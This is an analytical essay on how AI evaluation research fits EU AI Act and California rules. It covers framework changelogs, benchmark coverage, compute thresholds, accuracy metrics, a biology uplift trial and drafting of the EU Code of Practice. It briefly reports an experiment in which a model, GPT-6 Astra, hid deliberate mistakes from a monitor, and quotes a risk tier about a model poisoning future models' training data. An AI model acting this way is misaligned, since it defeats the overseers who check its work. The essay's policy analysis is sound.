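Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. Existing rules require less. California requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU's Code of Practice requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A developer could arguably satisfy either rule with a paragraph describing general themes. The strict rate was no lower in the five revisions after California's law took effect (67%) than in the three before it (60%), but this comparison covers too few revisions, by different companies, to show what effect the law had.

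For some revisions, Anthropic already publishes a redline, a copy of the framework with every edit marked, which the rules don't require. Zhu checked the redline for the change from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that it showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's two written summaries omitted or only partly described two of them. Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision.

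Zhu thinks a redline would satisfy the proposed duty, but this seems too generous. The redline for version 3.1 contained 15 edits, six of them editorial, and Anthropic published nothing that stated the direction of two of the five material changes. In a longer document, readers could easily miss a weakened promise among hundreds of punctuation fixes. A short list of the material changes alongside the redline would solve this. The main practical objection is that developers would have to decide which changes are material, but the near-perfect agreement about this in Zhu's sample suggests that clear rules can settle most cases.

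A duty to list changes wouldn't stop developers from weakening their frameworks, and legal minimums may even encourage them to do so. Microsoft said it lengthened its interval from six months to twelve to "align with regulatory obligations", and the EU Code allows at most twelve months between framework assessments. The proposed duty would at least have made Microsoft state that the interval had doubled.

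Officials may know more than the public about these revisions. Signatories to the Code must send each framework update to the AI Office within five business days, and the copy they send may include explanations of changes that were not mentioned in a public announcement. Even if it doesn't, the Office can compare the old and new texts itself.

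## How well research measures fit legal categories

Even with a complete test report, an official still has to decide whether the test measured what the law regulates. Researchers design tests to answer research questions, such as whether one model reasons better than another, while legislators choose terms such as "high-impact capabilities" and "appropriate level of accuracy" without a particular test in mind.

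### Sorting benchmark questions by legal category

The EU's Code of Practice lists capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do) that may contribute to systemic risk. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted how many questions in well-known benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) relate to each one. They found 23 benchmarks in documents published by five large developers and chose five of those benchmarks. They also added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions that none of the developers had cited.

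The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, too many to label by hand. Human experts labelled a sample of 597, and the researchers tested three language models on the same sample. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities (1 is perfect agreement), so the researchers used it to label the full set. A question could receive several labels.

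| Capability or propensity | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

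The agreement scores provide little evidence about the rare categories. If 31 questions in 194,955 concern hacking, a random sample of 597 would contain about 0.1 of them on average, so the sample could hardly test whether Gemini recognises such questions. The zeros are still believable, because these benchmarks consist mostly of exam questions, common-sense puzzles and tests of social bias, which give a model no overseer to evade.

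The choice of benchmarks matters more. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests because they considered them measures of technical performance, although programming is surely part of automated AI research. They also left out SecureBio's biology tests, which OpenAI and Anthropic cite, but included a bias benchmark that both companies also cite. And a count of benchmark questions can't include an experiment like OpenAI's, in which GPT-6 Astra hid deliberate mistakes from a monitor, even though that experiment directly tests evading oversight. The study therefore supports their main conclusion, that popular public benchmarks can't support a systemic-risk assessment by themselves, but it doesn't show that developers fail to test for these dangers.

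The study's percentages are less reliable than its zero counts. It counts 115,700 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, but the actual test has only about 14,000. The larger figure matches the full download, most of which is practice material for training models. The study also reports 88.2% coverage for harmful manipulation, which it gets by adding the counts for five categories, including hallucination and bias. This counts some questions twice and treats factual errors, such as a wrong date in a history exam, as manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, have the specific label for manipulation, persuasion or deception.

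On that narrower count, manipulation is about as neglected as loss of control, which the study puts at 0.4%. The Code names four main risks but doesn't say which capabilities contribute to each, so the researchers had to draw those links themselves, and their results depended heavily on which links they chose.

Other researchers have since built tests around EU categories. EU-Agent-Bench, released later in 2025, puts AI agents in invented situations and checks their behaviour against EU legal norms. But a test on the right topic may not measure risk, which the AI Act defines as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a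 principled reason for the levels.

Yu and colleagues propose getting closer to a probability by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real use. They apply this formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, but two of their four results don't follow from it. The model refused 80.6% of requests involving violence or extremism, which make up 0.79% of real queries. The formula therefore gives about 1.5 unrefused requests per 1,000 queries, but the paper reports 11.5. For sexual content, the formula gives about 9 per 1,000, but the paper reports 1.2. After correction, sexual content has the highest rate instead of violence. Their broader point still holds, because the corrected rates differ by a factor of about 800 while the refusal rates all lie between 81% and 98%.

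### Training compute as a legal proxy

Few legal terms about AI risk are specified numerically. The main exception is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) observes that no major framework has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms.

The idea comes from research on scaling. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that a language model's prediction errors shrink smoothly as developers increase its size, its training data and the compute they spend on it. Someone who knows how much compute went into a model can therefore make a rough guess at its ability before testing it. For most language models, a simple formula gives the amount:

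training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives an example from the European Commission, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens:

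6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²²

This is just below 10²³ operations, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives as one sign that a model is general-purpose. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, which puts it in the systemic-risk class. A model with 100 billion parameters would pass that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. California's SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A 2023 US executive order used the same figure until President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

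The best argument for using compute as a legal threshold is that developers can estimate it from their plans, before there is a model to test. The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and a developer could not know that in advance if the threshold were a test score. Compute also doesn't depend on elicitation or on how evaluators score refusals, so two engineers with the same training logs should get nearly the same figure.

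Outsiders don't have those logs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify the compute that developers report, or to confirm that they have disclosed every relevant training run. Even an honest estimate can be rough. In another of the Commission's examples, training a model takes 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and uses 6.5 × 10²³ operations. That implies the chips ran at about half their top speed. If they ran at 35% of top speed, the total would be 4.6 × 10²³. An error of this size matters only near a threshold, where a developer has the most reason to dispute the estimate.

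A larger problem is that models trained with the same compute can differ in ability. In 2022 Google's DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which was a quarter the size of its earlier model Gopher, on more than four times as much text. Training each took roughly 5 to 6 × 10²³ operations, but Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the MMLU benchmark and Gopher scored 60%.

Training compute also leaves out the computing a model uses when it answers. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons at length or tries many answers. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, and the saving must vary greatly between tasks. But they show how a model could stay below both thresholds and still do what legislators expected only from models above them.

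Compute thresholds can also miss specialised models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concerns a biology model trained with about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. The Commission could still designate it, because Article 51 of the AI Act also allows a decision based on a model's capabilities or impact, provided the model counts as general-purpose. SB 53 has no equivalent provision for models below 10²⁶ operations. The EU rules are therefore less likely to exclude a dangerous model altogether, but officials have to notice the model before they can designate it.

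Neither the EU nor California appears to have changed its threshold in 2026. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, September 2026) still gives 10²⁵ as the EU rule after the Digital Omnibus. A search found no amendment to California's figure, and the state's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to make its first recommendations on whether to update the definition.

The EU has more reason to revisit its threshold of 10²⁵. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises every year, but the threshold is fixed until the Commission amends it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within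 months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments. Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art".

Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall is unclear, because it depends on what the law is meant to cover. The threshold should rise as the most advanced models grow if the law is meant to cover only those models, but it should fall if the law is meant to cover any model that could help someone build a weapon, since better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. The Act's definition supports raising it, but some of the dangers that the Code addresses are reasons to lower it.

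### Four choices behind "accuracy"

"Accuracy" means different things in machine learning and in the AI Act. In machine learning, it is the share of a system's predictions that are correct. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", which means roughly how well a system does its job. When the Commission asked for harmonised standards on accuracy, it warned against confusing the Act's meaning with statistical accuracy.

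Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, identify four choices that a developer must make before it can claim to meet the requirement. Each is technical, because someone has to build it into a test, and normative, because it decides which errors matter most. They use software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, as their example. Suppose that three systems each examine 10,000 moles, of which 20 are melanomas:

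| System | Melanomas found | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which never raises an alarm | 0 | 0 | 99.8% | 0% | none |
| B | 12 | 20 | 99.7% | 60% | 38% |
| C | 18 | 300 | 97.0% | 90% | 6% |

A developer must first choose a metric. Recall is the share of melanomas that the system finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. System A has the highest accuracy, but it is useless.

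The developer must next choose how to balance the metrics. A common method, the F1 score, combines precision and recall into one number. B scores 0.46 and C scores 0.11, but C finds six more melanomas than B and raises 280 more false alarms. Anyone who thinks that missing a melanoma is worse than about 47 unnecessary check-ups should prefer C. A developer that goes by the F1 score would choose B, and so in effect decide that missing a melanoma is not that bad, perhaps without noticing.

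The results also depend on the choice of test data. The test set has only 20 melanomas, so C's recall of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 97%, and the estimate for any subgroup would be even less certain. A developer can balance its data by sex and by ethnicity separately and still have too few Black women to tell whether the system works for them.

Finally, the developer must decide what score is good enough. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a system replacing a dermatologist should outperform dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a family doctor might not need to. They expect the planned European standard to explain how to select and document metrics but to let developers decide what score is acceptable. They consider this unavoidable because the law covers so many kinds of system, and they ask developers to document the reasons for their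 choices.

Documentation would be more useful if it always included four counts: melanomas found, melanomas missed, false alarms and correct all-clears. A reader could calculate every figure in the table from these counts, but couldn't recover the counts from an F1 score. There is time to settle the format, since the duties for AI in products such as medical devices now start in August 2028.

The paper also shows how easily a metric loses its meaning. It opens with an app that "claims to detect melanoma with '99.8% accuracy'", but the Associated Press headline it cites gave that rate only for "ruling out cancer". Presumably, when the app reported no cancer, it was right 99.8% of the time. That rate doesn't measure how many melanomas the app found. The criticism of the app still holds, because in the invented case system A would rule out cancer just as accurately.

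### Letter grades with visible parts

The Systemic Risk Index, from a group called EuroSafeAI, condenses much more evidence than an F1 score does. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* describes how the index uses 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks to give each model one of fifteen grades, from F- to A+, on each of the Code's four main risks. But readers can recover much of the detail by opening a grade to see which benchmarks produced it, with a short description and a link to each source.

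Models may have memorised published questions, so the index bases its grades on reworded versions and on invented workplace scenarios that contain the same request. Readers can choose between a model's average score and a worst-case score, which counts only its lowest result on each item. Google's Gemma 4 31B, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B all average between 72.3 and 72.5 points, but their worst-case scores are 50, 49 and 36.

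Across all 18 models, the worst-case score was between about 15 and 37 points lower than the average. Part of this gap is arithmetic, since a model that behaves safely 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of doing so five times in a row, if the attempts are independent. The worst-case score is more relevant to a determined attacker, who can keep rewording a request, while the average is more relevant to ordinary users.

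Readers can use a slider to set how much a model's general ability counts against it. The score can depend only on how the model behaved, only on how capable it is, or on a mix of the two. If only capability counts, the least capable model looks safest. Moving the slider can change how the models rank. No setting is legally correct, because the Code covers both capabilities and propensities but gives no weights for combining them.

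The grades can also be hard to reconcile with developers' own ratings. When a benchmark asks for dangerous help, a refusal should improve a model's grade in the index, but OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers when it measured Astra's knowledge of biology. OpenAI's models get an A- in the index for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, which wouldn't contradict a "High" biology rating, because the grade mainly reflects what a model will do and the rating reflects what it might be able to do.

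Because the index is open, some of its weaknesses are visible. A human checked a sample of its reworded questions and found that only half of the paraphrases about manipulation still tested the same harm, although that sample had just eight pairs. Two language models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies with the best overall grades, graded many of the answers. The models agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other, so their origin may not have affected the results much.

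Most of the 21 users surveyed about the index felt that they understood its scores, but only 10 said they understood what a score does not represent. Letting readers inspect the parts of a grade evidently doesn't ensure that they will see its limits.

### Evidence that ages

A benchmark score can become less informative even if nobody edits it. In *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), Esposito and Zhang describe the usefulness of a question with a formula:

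usefulness = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how well developers or models already know the question. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches ability. As models improve, they answer easy questions correctly every time, so only the hardest ones still reveal differences between them.

This result follows from how Esposito and Zhang set up the formula, so it isn't independent evidence, but it fits the history of benchmarks. For example, models surpassed human scores on SuperGLUE, a language test, within 18 months of its release. A high score on an old test may therefore show only that a model is better than the models of a few years ago.

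Trials with human participants go out of date in a different way, because their results remain true of the people and models tested, but developers release newer models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of its kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety classifiers were switched off.

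Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to succeed, and they calculate that with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

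Other results favour the AI group. More of its members succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), and it was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models probably helped novices a little.

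This result neither confirms nor refutes a threshold that a developer applies to a model from late 2026. The best models in the trial included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was added partway through. Later models may give better advice. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. More skilled users might have got more help from the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate.

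The trial also used a different baseline from OpenAI's 2025 framework. The framework sets its "High" biology threshold at meaningful help for novices relative to the tools available in 2021. The trial compared AI with the 2025 internet, which may have been more useful than the 2021 internet even with AI tools blocked.

The trial weakens the common argument that models with high test scores greatly help beginners. Models that beat experts on written biology tests in mid-2025 did not help novices do dramatically better in a laboratory, so a high score by itself is poor evidence of such help. Because the gap between test scores and practical help could have narrowed since then, the trial can't show that today's high-scoring models are harmless.

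Repeating the trial with newer models would help, but it would have to be much larger. If about 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 630 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues finished their experiment in August 2025 and published in February 2026. With delays like that, a regulator deciding about a new model will usually have trial results only for older ones. The regulator could still use those results by giving the old and new models the same written tests. The trial is still relevant if the new model scores about the same, but much less reassuring if it scores far higher.

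## How findings became text in codes and standards

People other than the researchers wrote the legal categories that the researchers' tests fit so badly. For the EU's Code of Practice, a group of independent experts wrote them, and companies, campaigners and governments commented on each version. The experts published three drafts before the final text of 10 July 2025, with notes explaining many of their changes, so a reader can trace a requirement from its first wording to its last.

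These notes cover objections more than research. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the experts received 427 submissions in an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The experts often give stakeholder feedback as the reason for a change, usually without naming the stakeholder, and seldom cite a study.

The table shows how three requirements changed. The third draft, of March 2025, falls between the last two columns.

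| Requirement | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | "inability to control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI models" | "inability to oversee and control" such models, leading to other dangers | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Outside evaluation | "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" | Needed only under certain conditions | Needed, with two exceptions |
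| Rigour | "high scientific rigour" | Four named qualities, with percentage targets | "at least the state of the art" in many cases, without targets |

### Loss of control

The first draft listed loss of control and automated AI research as separate systemic risks. Five weeks later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) renamed loss of control "loss of human oversight" and widened it to include automated research as an example. A model that greatly speeds up AI research while staying under its developer's control clearly belonged on the first list, but under the second draft a developer could argue that such a model didn't count because nobody had lost oversight.

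In their note on this part of the draft, the experts explain that capabilities "are not risks in themselves", which is probably why automated research no longer has a separate place. They don't mention the new name. If a developer had revised its safety framework this way, Zhu might well have counted the renaming as a silent revision.

One of the experts' criteria for listing a risk was whether major international documents already recognised it. They named four such documents, including the interim version of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI and the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima Process. They cited no experiment or study for the definition of loss of oversight itself. The category therefore rested largely on agreement among international bodies, and readers would have to check those documents to learn what evidence the bodies had.

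The third draft, published in March 2025, restored the old name. One of its sample risk tiers describes a model that "sabotages the development and use of future models" by poisoning their training data. The final text focuses on whether people can direct, modify or shut down a model, and treats evading oversight as one way they might lose that ability. The difference matters to testers. When GPT-6 Astra hid deliberate mistakes from a monitor, that was direct evidence about oversight but much weaker evidence about whether anyone could have shut the model down.

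### When outsiders have to test a model

The first draft called for developers to ensure sufficient independent testing before release, and invited comment on when such testing might be unnecessary or even counterproductive. Respondents disagreed sharply, and on this issue the second draft does identify one side as developers. They worried that a strict rule would amount to a system of official approval before release, and that there weren't yet enough qualified evaluators. Other respondents wanted mandatory testing.

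As a compromise, the experts required outside assessment of a risk unless the developer had the expertise to assess it and could show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market. A large developer could therefore avoid outside testing by arguing that its new model was no riskier than its competitors' models, even if no outsider had tested those either. A developer that looked for evaluators in good faith and found none could also rely on its own assessment, provided it explained this in its report to the AI Office.

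In March 2025, the *Position Statement* from interface, a European think tank that wanted mandatory assessments, called the question "fiercely contested". Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* reports that technology industry bodies considered the third draft's external assessments "burdensome". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, welcomed changes that made it harder for developers to exempt themselves. Both sides seem to have agreed that the draft had become stricter.

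The final text, as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, requires evaluations by "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" in addition to the developer's own. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the two exceptions, which apply if the model has already proved comparably safe or if the developer can't secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. The duty had narrowed in December and then widened again. Its main exception also improved, because it now depends on whether the model is safe, not just on whether it is no riskier than others on the market.

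That exception could still cover many models. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker calls it "pretty broad ranging" and imagines a developer that releases three sizes of model at once. If the developer shows that the largest is safe and gives the others similar safeguards, it may not have to show this separately for each of them. This is reasonable if the smaller models are less capable and their safeguards work equally well, but somebody has to check the safeguards.

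The Code also leaves open how much access evaluators should get. The Future of Life Institute lists examples of adequate access, including a model's internal activations, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. Developers and evaluators still have to negotiate what is adequate for a particular test.

### From rigour to targets and back

In the first draft, the experts required "high scientific rigour" and asked readers what the gold standard should be. In the second, they answered that an evaluation should have internal validity (its result is true in the test setting), external validity (the result is a good guide to behaviour elsewhere), reproducibility (other people get the same result) and portability (other people can easily run it). They compared this standard to that of peer review at a major machine learning conference or journal.

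They also proposed percentage targets. For example, if a developer's report relied on eight evaluations, six would need high internal and external validity, two would need to be fully portable (unless the company was small), and all eight would need a statement of their uncertainty. For the highest risk tier, someone would also need to have reproduced half of the evaluations.

Such targets are easy to check but can reward developers for leaving evaluations out of their reports. A developer with five valid evaluations out of eight would miss the 75% target, but could reach 83% by omitting two of the invalid ones, even if those two had the most worrying results. The developer would also decide, at least at first, which evaluations were valid.

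The third draft has no such targets and states that readers should not expect any in the final Code. In its words, it instead "sharpened the reporting Commitments", and one of its drafting principles was to avoid the unnecessary use of "proxy terms or metrics". The final *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) states that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a developer can conclusively rule out the risk with a less advanced method. It still calls for valid and reproducible evaluations.

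The rules on elicitation changed in a similar way. The second draft called for engineers to spend 75% as many hours drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities as they spent on eliciting performance in the company's largest non-safety project. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the final Code instead requires methods that minimise under-elicitation and match what people misusing the model could do. This is closer to what matters, since a few skilled engineers may achieve more than many careless ones. The new requirement isn't necessarily weaker, but it leaves more to discretion. An official could have checked the hours against timesheets, but would need expert judgement to decide whether testers tried as hard as a determined criminal.

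Two other changes in the third draft make results harder to compare. The experts dropped a requirement to define risk tiers, where possible, on a fixed scale shared by all signatories, because it conflicted with the freedom to define tiers in different ways. Two developers can therefore put similar models in tiers with different names and meanings, and an official has to read both frameworks to discover the difference. The experts also replaced mandatory re-evaluation every six months with more flexible triggers, to avoid unnecessary work.

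### The report that managers use

The first draft would have required the report a developer sent to the AI Office to be "the same as what is used internally" to decide whether to develop or release a model, so a company could not have given officials a more reassuring version than its own managers had read.

The second draft dropped the rule. Some respondents had called it onerous, and the experts added that it might lead legal departments to require strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. This objection is serious because people investigate less freely when they expect a regulator to read whatever they write. But the rule would have made one kind of distortion much harder, and the second draft included no substitute.

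The experts instead asked for a clear chain of reasoning from the evidence to the safety claims that justified a release. They also asked developers to state when their conclusions "would no longer hold", and the final Code keeps a version of this duty. The duty is valuable for conclusions like METR's about Anthropic, which rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities.

### Extreme harms and fundamental rights

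The longest-running dispute about the Code was over which harms count as systemic. Both sides can cite the AI Act's definition. It says a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which suggests dangers that only the most advanced models pose. But the harms it lists include negative effects on fundamental rights, health, safety and society as a whole.

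The first draft's list of systemic risks included large-scale illegal discrimination. The second draft kept this category but excluded intentional misuse from it. Commenting on the third draft, the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the range of risks had narrowed and that the safeguards were "considerably diluted from the first draft". Discrimination is not among the final Code's four specified risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that fundamental rights remain in a broader group of risks, which developers consider when identifying other systemic risks. A developer now has to assess discrimination only if the developer itself identifies it as a systemic risk of its model.

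There is a reasonable case for the short list. Discrimination can come from a simple scoring formula as easily as from the most advanced model, and other laws already prohibit it. A company that sells a model may know little about how an employer will use it, and the employer can better check the results. A list that covered every harm AI can cause would leave less time for the dangers that only a few developers can test for.

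*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* argues the opposite by analogy with finance, where regulators call a risk systemic if a failure could spread through connected institutions. A bank doesn't have to be unusually advanced to start a crisis. Similarly, if hiring, lending and content moderation all depend on the same biased model, its errors appear in all of them at once. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, lists fundamental rights as one of its four categories of systemic risk.

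If employers used one model to screen 10 million job applications, and it lowered the chance of an interview by one percentage point for 2 million applicants from a minority group, about 20,000 people would lose an interview. No applicant could detect this alone, and there would be no single event to report as an incident. Whether this harm belongs in the Code depends on whether "systemic" refers to a model's power or to the number of people who depend on the model, and the Act's definition includes both.

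The Code gave evasion of human oversight priority over discriminatory bias, although far less public testing had been done on it. One of the second draft's criteria for listing a risk was that people had already shown how to assess it, yet Prandi and colleagues found tens of thousands of benchmark questions about discriminatory bias and none about evading human oversight. The choice reflected a judgement about severity, not the strength of the available evidence. It may have been right, since a severe danger can deserve attention before anyone knows how to measure it.

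Some of those who wanted changes did not want a longer list. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, objected in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the third draft enshrined "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk" while reducing transparency requirements. It worried about the effect on smaller organisations.

### Changes without a public explanation

The drafting notes record the reasons the experts chose to give. A note that credits "stakeholder feedback" could mean feedback from one large developer or a hundred charities, and the number of submissions doesn't show how much weight anyone gave them. The notes also don't show what people said in private meetings, or whether a reason was decisive or just the most presentable one.

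The largest gap covers the last four months, from March to July 2025, when the experts settled the wording that now matters most but published no further draft. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that several members of the European Parliament accused the Commission of allowing last-minute removals of public transparency measures and weaker provisions on risk assessment. They wrote in their letter that most developers had reportedly received the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on the changes. If so, the companies the Code would bind had a chance to comment on wording that elected legislators hadn't seen.

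This doesn't prove that developers obtained the changes. In a statement that appears in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs described "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". A Commission lawyer might have removed a duty because the Act gave no basis for it, and the published text would look the same as if a company had asked for the removal. The final rule on outside evaluation was stricter than the December version that developers had criticised, so they didn't get everything they wanted.

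### What Commitment 8 requires

Commitment 8 of the Code concerns who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. It began in the first draft as a general request for "adequate ownership" at all levels, including executives and the board. For the second draft, the experts drafting the Code borrowed from a model published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, in which managers own the risks their work creates, specialists support and monitor the managers, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board.

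The final text has four responsibilities that closely match this model: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret them. It examines the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also applies the EU law principles of proportionality, which limits a burden to what the aim justifies, and *effet utile*, which favours readings that give a rule practical effect. The report then compares the commitment with good practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities for implementation and a detailed checklist for assigning the four responsibilities.

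The method of interpretation could change what a developer has to do. Imagine a 30-person company whose head of safety both runs and checks its risk assessments. Someone reading only the words might conclude that the company has assigned both responsibilities. Someone considering the purpose of the words would object that people can't independently check their own work. Someone applying proportionality might excuse the company because it is small.

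The report names three methods of interpretation, and comparing earlier drafts isn't one of them. The notes explaining why the experts changed a phrase may therefore have little influence on what the phrase comes to mean. Interpretation adds detail from legal reasoning and other industries, so it can make a rule more precise without recovering any of the evidence behind it.

The checklist isn't binding, and the Court of Justice has final authority on EU law. But a compliance officer with a deadline will probably find a checklist easier to use than the Code, so it may shape what companies do long before a court considers the question.

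### How a European standard is made

The Code is meant to be temporary. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the AI Act is a product safety law and relies heavily on harmonised standards, which give developers a presumption of conformity that the Code does not.

The process starts with a formal request from the Commission. In 2023 it asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, divides the work among groups of experts. National standards bodies then collect comments on a draft and vote on it. If it passes, the Commission checks it against the request. The presumption of conformity begins only when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

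JTC 21 works by consensus, which in standards bodies means that no important interest keeps opposing the text on a substantive issue. Not everyone has to agree, but a determined group can often keep a number out of the text. This may help explain why the planned accuracy standard will probably let developers decide what score is acceptable.

The experts on the committee come from national delegations, and their employers usually pay for their time. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half of the members worked for companies or consultancies. European organisations representing trade unions, consumer groups and small businesses can take part but not vote. Companies have much of the necessary expertise, and a standard that ignored how engineers build models would be useless, but a committee with this membership will tend to hear more about what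 a requirement would cost companies than about how it would protect people.

The standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their August 2025 deadline. That October, they adopted emergency measures, including one that lets them publish a draft without a second vote if the first succeeds, and aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. As of December 2026, the postponed duties for high-risk systems are at least a year away, and developers of general-purpose models still rely on the Code.

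### Who defines compliance in the meantime

When a standard is delayed, other documents give the rule its content. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (2026) argues that when a law is vague and no standard exists, the developer's own documents gradually become the standard. For example, if a government agency uses AI to look for fraud and nobody has defined an acceptable rate of false accusations, the agency or its supplier has to pick a rate and write down why. When wrongly accused people complain, courts and regulators will look at that document first, because they have nothing else to compare the system with.

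In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a risk-scoring algorithm helped the tax authority wrongly accuse about 26,000 families of fraud, and parents with immigrant backgrounds suffered disproportionately. According to the article, no published standard existed that would have forced a correction before the harm grew. A standard might not have been enough, since officials can ignore one, but the families and their lawyers could have cited it.

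A good test of a rule, proposed by Just Security, is whether a regulator can use it to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. The final Code passes this test more clearly on outside evaluation than on rigour, because an official can find out whether an independent evaluator tested a model but has to argue about what counts as the state of the art.

The article recommends that lawyers and engineers draft provisions together. If one group writes a text and the other only reviews it, the writers' vocabulary tends to stay. Joint drafting wouldn't remove the companies' incentive to keep requirements loose, as the article acknowledges, but it might have exposed problems earlier, such as the two meanings of "accuracy".

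Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, make a related complaint about the tests. Normally, experts agree on a technical standard and a recognised body approves it. In most industries, engineers agree on the standard before testing products against it. In AI, a company's test often comes first and takes the standard's place. People then treat the company as an authority on child safety or elections because it has published an evaluation on the subject.

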